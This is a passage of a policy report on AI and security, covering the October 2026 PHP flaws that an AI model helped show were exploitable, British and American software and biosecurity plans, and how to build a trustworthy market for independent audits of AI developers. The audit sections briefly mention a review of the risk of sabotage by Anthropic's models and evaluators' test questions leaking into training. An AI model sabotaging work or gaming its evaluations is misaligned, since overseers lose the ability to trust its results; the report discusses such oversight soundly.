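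PHP is an uncomfortable test of the German approach, because the flaws that caused the emergency in October 2026 remained despite the agency's funding and a professional security audit. The PHP Foundation (2025), a non-profit that pays developers to work on the language, listed the agency among its three largest sponsors. The foundation's developers made about 42 per cent of the changes to PHP's core in 2025, according to its annual report. The French company Quarkslab spent almost two months auditing the code in 2024, working with the foundation and OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges such audits.

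### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The problem began when a PHP program ran out of memory. The software jumped to its clean-up routine and left half-built data behind, which an attacker could exploit to take control of the server. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying fault for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They didn't see it as urgent at first and struggled to find a fix that wouldn't break other people's extensions.

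The fault looked more serious after August 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to show that attackers could exploit it. Calif's chief executive said experts had dismissed this type of flaw as too hard to exploit, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. The demonstration turned the maintainers' delay at the fourth step into an emergency at the fifth.

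OpenAI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the week before the planned announcement. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reported that the technical details and working attack code leaked on 20 October, and that the maintainers released their fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reported that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, saw hundreds of thousands of hacking attempts within two hours of the announcement.

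Many of the websites that went offline were shut down as a precaution and had not been hacked. The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) describes these shutdowns at French prefectures, Dutch hospitals, the Port of Rotterdam and Japan's tax agency. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre sent 50,000 notifications telling businesses and other organisations what to do, according to News' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026). Organisations that had to shut down services would have benefited more from being able to install the update within an hour than from a better tool for finding flaws.

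Administrators were slow to install the repairs. The security company Censys first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable installations out of 119 million, and later around 29 million. Both numbers are uncertain because many administrators now hide which version they run, and some repaired copies keep their old version number. Nearly 73 per cent of installations ran versions that were no longer officially supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The maintainers issued emergency repairs for three of the unsupported versions but not for the oldest ones. In at least one campaign, attackers combined the PHP flaws with another weakness to take over 25 servers that appeared to belong to the US government.

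The foundation had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws before they were disclosed. Finding a flaw can therefore make people less safe for a while, if attackers learn of it before users install the fix. Leaving these flaws alone would also have been risky, because someone else might have found them with the next generation of downloadable models.

More money would probably have helped. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, its executive director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed changes as a year ago, but the number of contributors has not doubled. In May the foundation had announced an industry-backed grant for a full-time security engineer for six months, whose tasks included planning how to pay for the work afterwards.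 PHP's developers credit the foundation's existing funding with letting several of them work on the emergency around the clock, but that funding had not been enough to get the repair finished in the two years before.

### British plans for software

The British government has had good results from using AI to find flaws in its own systems. In weekly hackathons, staff scanned public code from nine departments and reported 407 findings. The AI models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. That excludes staff time, which was the scarce resource because the models produced possible flaws faster than people could check them. The models could also trace weaknesses across several connected services, which conventional scanners can't do.

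By October the government was crediting two pilots with helping to identify and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities (WAM, 2026). Officials confirmed that one of them, Project Dromos, had found more than 1,300 across 18 departments (CNA, *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*). They said they had fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that any of the flaws had been exploited, but they did not say how many of the less serious ones remained. The counts also mix trivial faults with dangerous ones, so they are a poor measure of how much safer the departments have become.

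Time to repair is a better measure. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Government has an advantage here because it can find a flaw in its own systems and order the repair.

Two new schemes will extend the work to systems that the government doesn't own. The £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend critical infrastructure, and includes a fund for British AI and security companies. Officials will also plan a "regulatory sandbox", where companies can try security agents under supervision. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI cyber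 defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the announcement left out when the tools would start work and how far they would act without human approval.

The new centre could easily find more flaws than anyone will fix, as happened in America. It will need a way to get owners to act on its warnings, and it will also find flaws in shared code that no British organisation maintains. Ten full-time maintainers, at an assumed £100,000 each, would cost £1 million a year. Spending this small part of the centre's budget on maintainers would probably improve security more than spending another £1 million on scanning.

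### American proposals for software

Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort, Operation Patchlight, to find and fix flaws in open-source software before attackers use them. It would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing power, and coordinate the work of AI companies, maintainers and industry. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already do some of this on a smaller scale. A public programme could cover neglected software that AI companies have no reason to choose. Involving maintainers is the right idea, but they would need pay as well as tools.

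The Great Refactor, a more ambitious proposal, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code into Rust, a newer programming language, before 2030. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of its memory, and attackers exploit many such mistakes. Rust prevents most of them automatically, so translation could remove whole categories of flaws at once instead of repairing them one at a time. A special-purpose research organisation could run the project.

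PHP's engine is written in C, and Rust's rules would probably have prevented the half-built data from becoming a way in for attackers. But the maintainers delayed their repair because they feared breaking other people's extensions, and a complete translation would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Translation also introduces mistakes. If AI translated 300 million lines and made one harmful error in every 100,000, it would create 3,000 new faults. The project therefore depends on good methods for proving that the new code behaves like the old, and ARIA's verification toolkit might help to supply them. Someone would also have to maintain the new version, and the existing maintainers may not know Rust.

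### Why biological defence is slower than attack

Software defenders can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, but biological defence has no equivalent. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers are held back mainly by a lack of information and practical know-how, which AI may help to supply. Defenders depend more on factories, equipment and buildings, which AI can't produce by itself. Attacks are also cheaper and quicker to prepare than the defences against them.

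Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and building up production took most of the time in between. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week of those 11 months. AI could save more time by choosing better candidates for trials or by improving manufacturing, but patients' immune systems still take weeks to respond, and regulators still need to see the trial results.

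Time matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a warning that comes 15 days earlier means that the response begins with one-eighth as many cases:

2^(15/5) = 8

Health services can trace the contacts of 100 people far more easily than those of 800, but that advantage disappears if officials wait 15 days to act on the warning.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab as an independent non-profit. It will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them, according to the official description carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and the British company Basecamp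 Research will provide biological AI models and expertise.

The companies' share comes mainly as credits for using their AI models, along with access to restricted models and technical support. The restricted models will be valuable for research, since a biologist working on defence may need answers that ordinary chatbots refuse to give. But credits can't pay for a laboratory building or a clinical trial. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they tie the lab to suppliers whose products create some of the risk it studies. OpenAI's Sam Altman says no company can deal with new biological threats alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

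Reid (2026) reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that the government announced separate money for developing countermeasures. The lab will need partners with this kind of funding. If nobody has money for trials or production of a promising antiviral, the lab will have sped up only its design, which was already the fastest part of the process.

### American proposals for biology

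Fist and colleagues put more weight on physical defences. Their largest detection proposal is a federal early-warning system costing $80 million a year. It would add metagenomic sequencing to existing programmes that sample travellers, wastewater and patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so unlike an ordinary test, it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

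For protection, they want a larger national stockpile of respirators and medicines, and factories kept ready to make new countermeasures. They also want BARDA, the US agency that funds medical countermeasures, to commit in advance to buying antivirals that work against many different viruses. Such drugs suit an advance commitment, as vaccines do, but officials would have to specify what the drugs must do against diseases that don't yet exist. They could require a drug to work against several known members of a virus family, although that would not guarantee it works against a new one.

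The table gives a judgement on which measures would be worth having if AI never helped a single attacker.

| Proposal | What it would do | Worth having without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning sequencing | Spot unfamiliar pathogens sooner | Yes, for natural epidemics |
| Stockpile of respirators and medicines | Protect people before a vaccine exists | Yes, especially respirators, which work against many airborne diseases |
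| Factories kept ready | Shorten the wait for new countermeasures | Yes, if they make ordinary products between emergencies |
| Advance purchases of antivirals | Reward drugs that work against many viruses | Yes, particularly if the drugs also treat common infections |
| Trials of air cleaning with ultraviolet light or glycol vapour | Show whether it reduces infections indoors | Yes for the trials, while subsidies for buildings should wait for the results |
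| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Keep dangerous sequences from unsuitable customers | Probably, although AI makes the case much stronger |
| Biological tests of AI models | Measure and reduce dangerous help | No |

The case for the early-warning system is perhaps the clearest. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 per cent a year and one would cost the United States $10 trillion. The expected loss is then $200 billion a year, and a system costing $80 million would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.04 per cent. Even if both assumptions were ten times too high, a 4 per cent reduction would be enough. These savings depend on somebody acting on the warning, so the stockpile and the ready factories belong in the same programme.

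### How much does AI help attackers?

Sceptics doubt that AI gives would-be biological attackers much practical help, because laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do and involves skills that people normally learn by practice. Fist and colleagues accept that the question is hotly debated and that the measured effect on novices was not significant as of mid-2025.

The main evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference of roughly one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

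The trial is good evidence that the AI models of 2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only novices, so it can't show what AI does for people with laboratory training.

The models in that trial are now more than a year old. According to Fist and colleagues, newer models have improved on every biology benchmark, including those that test laboratory troubleshooting. High scores on written questions don't prove that a novice could carry out the work, and only another trial can show whether one could. Governments should pay for regular trials with both novices and trained biologists, because a result that takes a year to produce will always describe models that attackers have already replaced.

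The dispute affects some spending decisions much more than others. A government that believes the sceptics has little reason to pay for biological tests of AI models, and a weaker reason to hurry with DNA screening. It would still want respirators and wastewater sequencing for the next natural epidemic. The sceptics have a weaker case in software, because AI has already produced a working attack from a fault that PHP's maintainers had set aside.

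## Building a market for AI assurance

Updated software and respirator stockpiles protect people regardless of which AI model causes harm, while assurance examines the developer itself. Developers can already buy audits from outside firms, but the results are hard for customers, insurers and officials to judge. Two auditors may both report finding no serious problem, even though one spent six months with the company's records and the other spent three days with its public chatbot.

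### Why buyers can't tell a good audit from a bad one

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Suppose a thorough audit costs £300,000 to carry out and a superficial one costs £30,000. A group of hospitals choosing an AI system would pay up to £400,000 for the thorough audit and £50,000 for the superficial one, if it could tell them apart. If it can't, and it believes that half of all audits are thorough, it will pay no more than the average of £225,000. Thorough auditors lose money at that price, so they leave, and the price falls to £50,000 or less. They can stay in business only if buyers believe that at least 71 per cent of audits are thorough:

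400p + 50(1 − p) = 300, so p = 0.71

Good audit firms can stay in business only if bad ones are rare. A government that helped many new firms start up without checking their work could therefore drive the good firms it already had out of the market.

In AI, the developer usually buys the audit and other people rely on it, which makes the problem worse. The developer may know which auditors are strict and choose a lenient one. Giving buyers better information doesn't help in that case, because the buyer doesn't want a better audit.

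Even an honest audit can mislead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor may correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss an internal tool with far broader permissions. The company may also change a filter or connect the model to new software the week after the audit. The report would then accurately describe the system the auditor tested, but not the one customers are using.

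### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four levels, so that readers know how much it could have missed.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through test access, and a few private documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
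| Moderate | Several months or more | Key systems in more depth, internal records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Several years | Every model, the training data and any company decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

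Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for all frontier AI, and moderate assurance soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates. Their dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. Very high assurance is meant for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China, and would use the chip verification technology that the Institute for Progress wants to fund.

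Many of the contributors work for organisations that would carry out or insure these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they would benefit from a larger market. But they acknowledge that the cheapest level, limited assurance, offers little, because the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it.

In the hospital example, the labels could split the market in two, with a separate price for each kind of audit. For that to work, someone has to stop auditors from selling limited assurance under a higher label. The labels also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change materially, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as material.

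### What auditors need

#### Standards

Auditors need a standard to measure companies against, but existing ones mostly cover how organisations manage AI. A company could meet ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and still release a dangerous model. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools. More than 38 per cent of them mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm, so an auditor could make a system worse even by using such a tool carefully.

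Standards also take years to write, while AI models change within months. A standard that is too specific will lead companies to prepare for the test and neglect the risks it leaves out, while one that is too vague lets them shop around for an auditor who interprets it generously. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing the goals and letting the methods change, as in financial auditing. This leaves more to auditors' judgement, so their skill and independence matter more.

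#### Skills

Frontier audits need people who understand machine learning, security, company governance and sometimes virology. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites British research with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

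Universities are the most obvious source of more auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors to work on audits part time, and restricting uncredentialed staff to technical tasks. This would increase capacity faster than a new degree course, but academics who hope to work for a developer later have their own reasons to avoid offending it.

#### Access to company information

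Even skilled auditors can do little without evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators have rarely if ever received training data, access to a model's internal workings or even basic documents about its training. They often have only days or weeks to work, under confidential contracts that let the developer influence what they publish. Some companies won't rule out training their models on the evaluators' questions, which could spoil the test for future use.

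Developers have legitimate concerns too. A model worth billions could leak from an auditor's laptop, and an auditor who works for two rivals could carry ideas from one to the other. Developers can partly address these concerns by having auditors run their tests inside a secure computing environment, where auditors can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test questions. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tested this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. For documents, companies can do what they do in mergers and let a few named people read sensitive files on site.

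#### Accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor or laboratory is competent to do a particular kind of assessment. In Britain, UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants it. When DSIT published the roadmap, some organisations issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, but UKAS had accredited none of them. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

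Brundage and colleagues want a more demanding scheme for frontier auditors, with a basic qualification and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. It would inspect finished audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Making it a private non-profit would let it pay competitive salaries, and requiring final government approval of its standards would give it authority.

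Auditors may also need some legal protection. A small firm that earns $500,000 from an audit can't afford a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after the audit report. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrow protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith. If the protection were too broad, nobody would be liable when an auditor missed something obvious.

### Britain's plan

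DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of audits in Britain, and each would certify something different.

| Model | What it certifies | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual auditors | Employers and customers can recognise trained people | Few courses exist, and the scope of the profession is unclear |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get a more consistent service | Methods are still changing, and certification is slow and expensive |
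| Accreditation | The audit firm | International recognition | Too few standards to assess firms against |

DSIT chose to start with professionalisation because it thought the market too immature for the other two. A certificate for a method might imply agreement among experts that doesn't exist. DSIT also points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, where certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the cost. A code of ethics and a list of necessary skills can come sooner, and DSIT suggests auditing could be the first speciality with its own qualification.

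The reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because qualifications don't change an auditor's incentives. Training may make an auditor who depends on one client better at finding reasons to pass that client.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to begin this work, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reported. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the founding members. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information auditors need. It will also recommend data standards and a path to a recognised profession.

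The consortium has observers and an industry advisory group, but its founding members include no frontier developer or specialist frontier evaluator. This will probably hurt the work on access to information most, because developers control the information and the consortium cannot make them share it.

#### The innovation fund

DSIT also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance tools, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money seems to have gone to the Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, Britain's measurement institute, which the government announced in January 2026. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, put the government's investment at £10.5 million, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that the centre forms part of the £11 million fund. Those figures leave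 about £500,000 for everyone else, roughly what DSIT spent on an earlier competition for bias-detection tools, which supported four teams. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described the fund as about to open for applications.

DSIT awarded the contract directly to NPL for an estimated four years from April 2026, so the centre will receive about £2.6 million a year (DSIT, 2026). The centre will research ways to measure AI systems and help companies validate new assurance products. A public laboratory is a reasonable place for this work, because reliable measurement is a public good and NPL doesn't compete with the firms that would use it. But small audit firms with ideas for new tools have gained much less than the original announcement suggested.

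### How big the market is

DSIT estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, employing 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based" assurance firms without reconciling it with the 524. Only 84 of the 524 specialised in assurance, and they contributed £360 million, just over a third of the total. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms such as consultancies, and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in house. Most of this market therefore differs from independent auditing, and very little of it concerns frontier models.

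The forecasts call for even more caution. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a summary of the research behind DSIT's figures, projects £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continues at the rate of the previous five years. That implies growth of about 18.5 per cent a year from 2024. Ministers now prefer a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years. DSIT says the market could reach that size if barriers to AI adoption are addressed, but the roadmap doesn't explain the calculation.

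For comparison, the UK's entire cyber security sector adds about £9.1 billion to the economy, according to the government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that the entire AI sector added £11.8 billion in 2024, double the year before, so very fast growth is possible. But £18.8 billion is best read as an aspiration, and a plan for public spending should work with the lower figure or less. Neither forecast measures quality, since worthless certificates would add as much to the economy as good ones sold at the same price.

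### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, each plant there with a high potential for pollution has had to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant chose and paid. The rules looked strict: auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

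Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about enough for a proper audit with a small profit.
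- Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. When engineers repeated the tests at plants in the comparison group, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

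Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from differences in the auditors' training or character.

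Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in its revised scheme of 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

The trial also shows why accurate audits may not be enough. Plants slightly over the limit rarely faced the regulator's harshest penalties and didn't noticeably cut their pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Better information changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

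### Applying the trial to AI developers

An equivalent system for AI would collect a levy from developers, and an independent body would assign their auditors and pay them from it. If ten companies each needed a moderate audit costing $1 million a year, the levy would have to raise $10 million a year, plus perhaps $2 million for rechecking. Large developers could easily afford that. Insurers or business customers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think these alternatives deserve urgent research but don't yet recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial.

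Rechecking AI audits would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could return within a couple of weeks and measure the same chimney. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, so it would have to preserve the version that the auditor examined. A second team could repeat a dangerous-capability test or confirm that managers followed the company's release procedure, but it couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore have to depend on the parts of an audit that others can reproduce, and auditors might then neglect the rest.

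#### A small pool of clients and auditors

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but frontier AI has only a handful of large developers and not many more organisations able to audit them.

Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a risk once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier companies willing to hire it. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, but consulting for the same developers would bring back the conflict of interest. A central fund would be a neater solution because the fund, rather than the developers, would pay the auditors.

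Random assignment also works less well when few auditors are eligible. Suppose five organisations can lead an audit, but two employ people who recently worked for the developer or own its shares, and one lacks the right specialists. That leaves two to choose between, and the developer probably knows both. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but allow other experts on the team to own them if they disclose it. They also suggest hiring the company's recent employees as subcontractors with narrow tasks.

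Spot checks deter less when each auditor does fewer audits. If an auditor falsifies 15 audits and each has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one is rechecked is:

1 − 0.8^15 = 0.96

With only four audits a year it falls to 0.59. An AI scheme should therefore recheck part of every audit.

Having few auditors also makes it hard to punish bad ones. If there are three competent auditors and the oversight body bars one, a third of the auditing capacity is lost. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large international networks. Public funding for new auditors would make it easier to punish bad ones, which is a better reason to spend the money than the size of the export market.

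### Where demand could come from

Having more and better auditors will help little if nobody hires them. DSIT's research found that most customers buy AI assurance to protect their reputation. In a survey of 1,347 British business leaders, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports limits on both supply and demand even in that sector, where failures can do the most harm.

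#### Voluntary purchase

Voluntary audits let developers and auditors try new methods without waiting for a law. Anthropic, for example, has asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and has let METR see an unredacted version of a related document. But the companies that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest, and they can stop the audits when the findings become embarrassing.

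Singapore has tried to build demand by bringing buyers and sellers together. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government, launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers often had to design their own tests, because general benchmarks were little help in assessing, say, a tool that summarises medical records. The foundation followed the pilot with a permanent testing programme in July 2025. Pairing buyers with testers is a cheap way to find out what customers need, but it mainly covers products built on AI models, so it adds little scrutiny of the companies that develop frontier models.

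#### Procurement

A government can require an audit from any developer that wants to sell to it, without needing a general law. Officials can ask for moderate assurance for a tool used in a hospital and less for one that drafts press releases. A large department can also ask for access that a small customer would never get.

Procurement requirements don't apply to companies that don't sell to governments. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has put off selling products altogether. Procurement also gives the buyer an interest in the supplier passing its assessment, especially once a department depends on the product.

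#### Insurance

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have good reason to want strict audits. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for insurance and a moderate audit costs $1 million. The audit pays for itself if the insurer cuts the premium by 10 per cent in response. For a small firm with a £5,000 premium, the same discount saves £500, which might buy a basic check but not an audit.

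Some insurers have begun excluding harm from AI, while others sell special policies for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to approve the exclusions, so that companies know which losses they would bear themselves. They expect insurance to work best for everyday failures in the use of AI. It does much less for catastrophes that would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay.

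#### Legal mandates

A legal duty to commission audits reaches companies that would never volunteer, but it can also create demand for bad audits. Gujarat required companies to submit audit reports or face closure, and the result was a market in cheap paperwork. Free-market critics such as Crews have a point that a compulsory audit nobody checks in effect taxes companies to subsidize auditors.

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious mandate, but much of it has yet to take effect. Under amendments agreed in 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery apply from 2 August 2028. The Act will also create less work for independent auditors than its reputation suggests, because developers can assess most systems in the first group themselves.

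The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of the most capable models can show compliance by following a code of practice that calls for independent external evaluation, though Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026. The code makes an exception if a company can't find a qualified evaluator. This is a strong argument for funding the supply of evaluators before funding demand for them, since companies will find the exception harder to use as more qualified evaluators enter the market.

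### Three precedents from computer security

#### Cryptographic validation

Since 1995 the United States and Canada have jointly validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its module, and government officials review the report before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information, so manufacturers have a strong reason to take part. The programme has issued about 5,000 certificates.

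In an early survey of 164 modules, laboratory tests found security flaws in 49 per cent and documentation errors in 96 per cent. Manufacturers had to correct these before getting a certificate, which is good evidence that an accredited laboratory can be useful even when the manufacturer pays it.

Validation has not guaranteed security, though. In 2017 researchers found that widely used Infineon chips, some of them in products certified under this programme and the Common Criteria, generated weak encryption keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. A certificate can also discourage repairs because it covers only one version, so an administrator may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

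The programme's biggest practical problem has been the wait for government review, which at times has been more than a year. Suppose laboratories submit 500 reports a year and officials can review 400. After three years, 300 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait nine months. If the government accredits more laboratories and submissions rise to 600 a year, the backlog after three years is 600 reports and the wait is 18 months. At the pace Kendall described, AI capabilities would double more than four times in that period. An AI scheme therefore needs to add reviewers as it adds auditors, or review only a sample of audits in depth. The US government has responded to its backlog with more automation and, since 2024, temporary certificates that need a lighter review.

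#### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as a way to approve cloud computing services for US government use. A cloud company pays an accredited assessor to examine its security. Once one agency has accepted the result, others can reuse it instead of repeating the work. Reusing assessments could also save a lot of work in AI, because many departments will want to use the same few models. Each department would still have to check its own settings and safeguards.

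FedRAMP was slow to deliver those savings. By 2019, 15 of 24 large agencies told congressional auditors that they didn't always use it, and one was running 90 cloud services outside the programme. Companies and agencies have reported costs from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Small suppliers also struggled to find an agency to sponsor their application. In 2025 the government began testing a faster route that needs no sponsor and relies more on automatic, continuous checks. This suits AI better than a long annual report, but automatic checks cover only what someone has already thought to measure.

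#### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, is far less ambitious. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access, and defences against malicious software. For the basic certificate, the organisation fills in a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. This costs from about £300 for the smallest firms to £600 for the largest. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. The government has required certification for some of its contracts since October 2014.

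The protections work when organisations apply them properly. Researchers at Lancaster University tested the five protections against 200 known weaknesses on networks modelled on small and medium-sized businesses, and found that they fully or partly countered nearly all of them. The government reports that organisations with the protections in place make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. That figure probably overstates the effect of certification, because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. The wealth manager St James's Place reported 80 per cent fewer security incidents after requiring Cyber Essentials Plus from its network of more than 2,000 partner businesses.

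Uptake of the scheme has been disappointing, even though it is cheap. In the government's 2025 survey, 12 per cent of businesses had heard of it and only 3 per cent said they followed it. St James's Place achieved higher uptake by making certification a condition of doing business with it, which suggests that a few large customers could do more for AI assurance than another awareness campaign.

| Scheme | Main source of demand | Who does the checking | Main problem | Use for AI assurance |
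|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic validation | Compulsory for US federal agencies | Accredited laboratories, then officials | Long queues and discouraged updates | Expand review capacity before demand |
| FedRAMP | US government cloud contracts | Accredited assessors, then agencies | High costs and agencies that ignored it | Reuse one audit across departments |
| Cyber Essentials | Some UK contracts and large customers | Assessors who review a questionnaire, with tests for the Plus version | Low uptake | A cheap basic check for firms that use AI |

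None of the three makes the assessor as independent as the auditors in the Gujarat trial, because the supplier normally chooses and pays the assessor. They work despite this partly because their requirements are fairly specific. Reviewers can see whether an encryption algorithm gives the right answer or a firewall is switched on. Whether a frontier developer has controlled its risks is much more a matter of opinion, so a paying client can more easily influence the assessor's judgement.

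### Signs of a failing market

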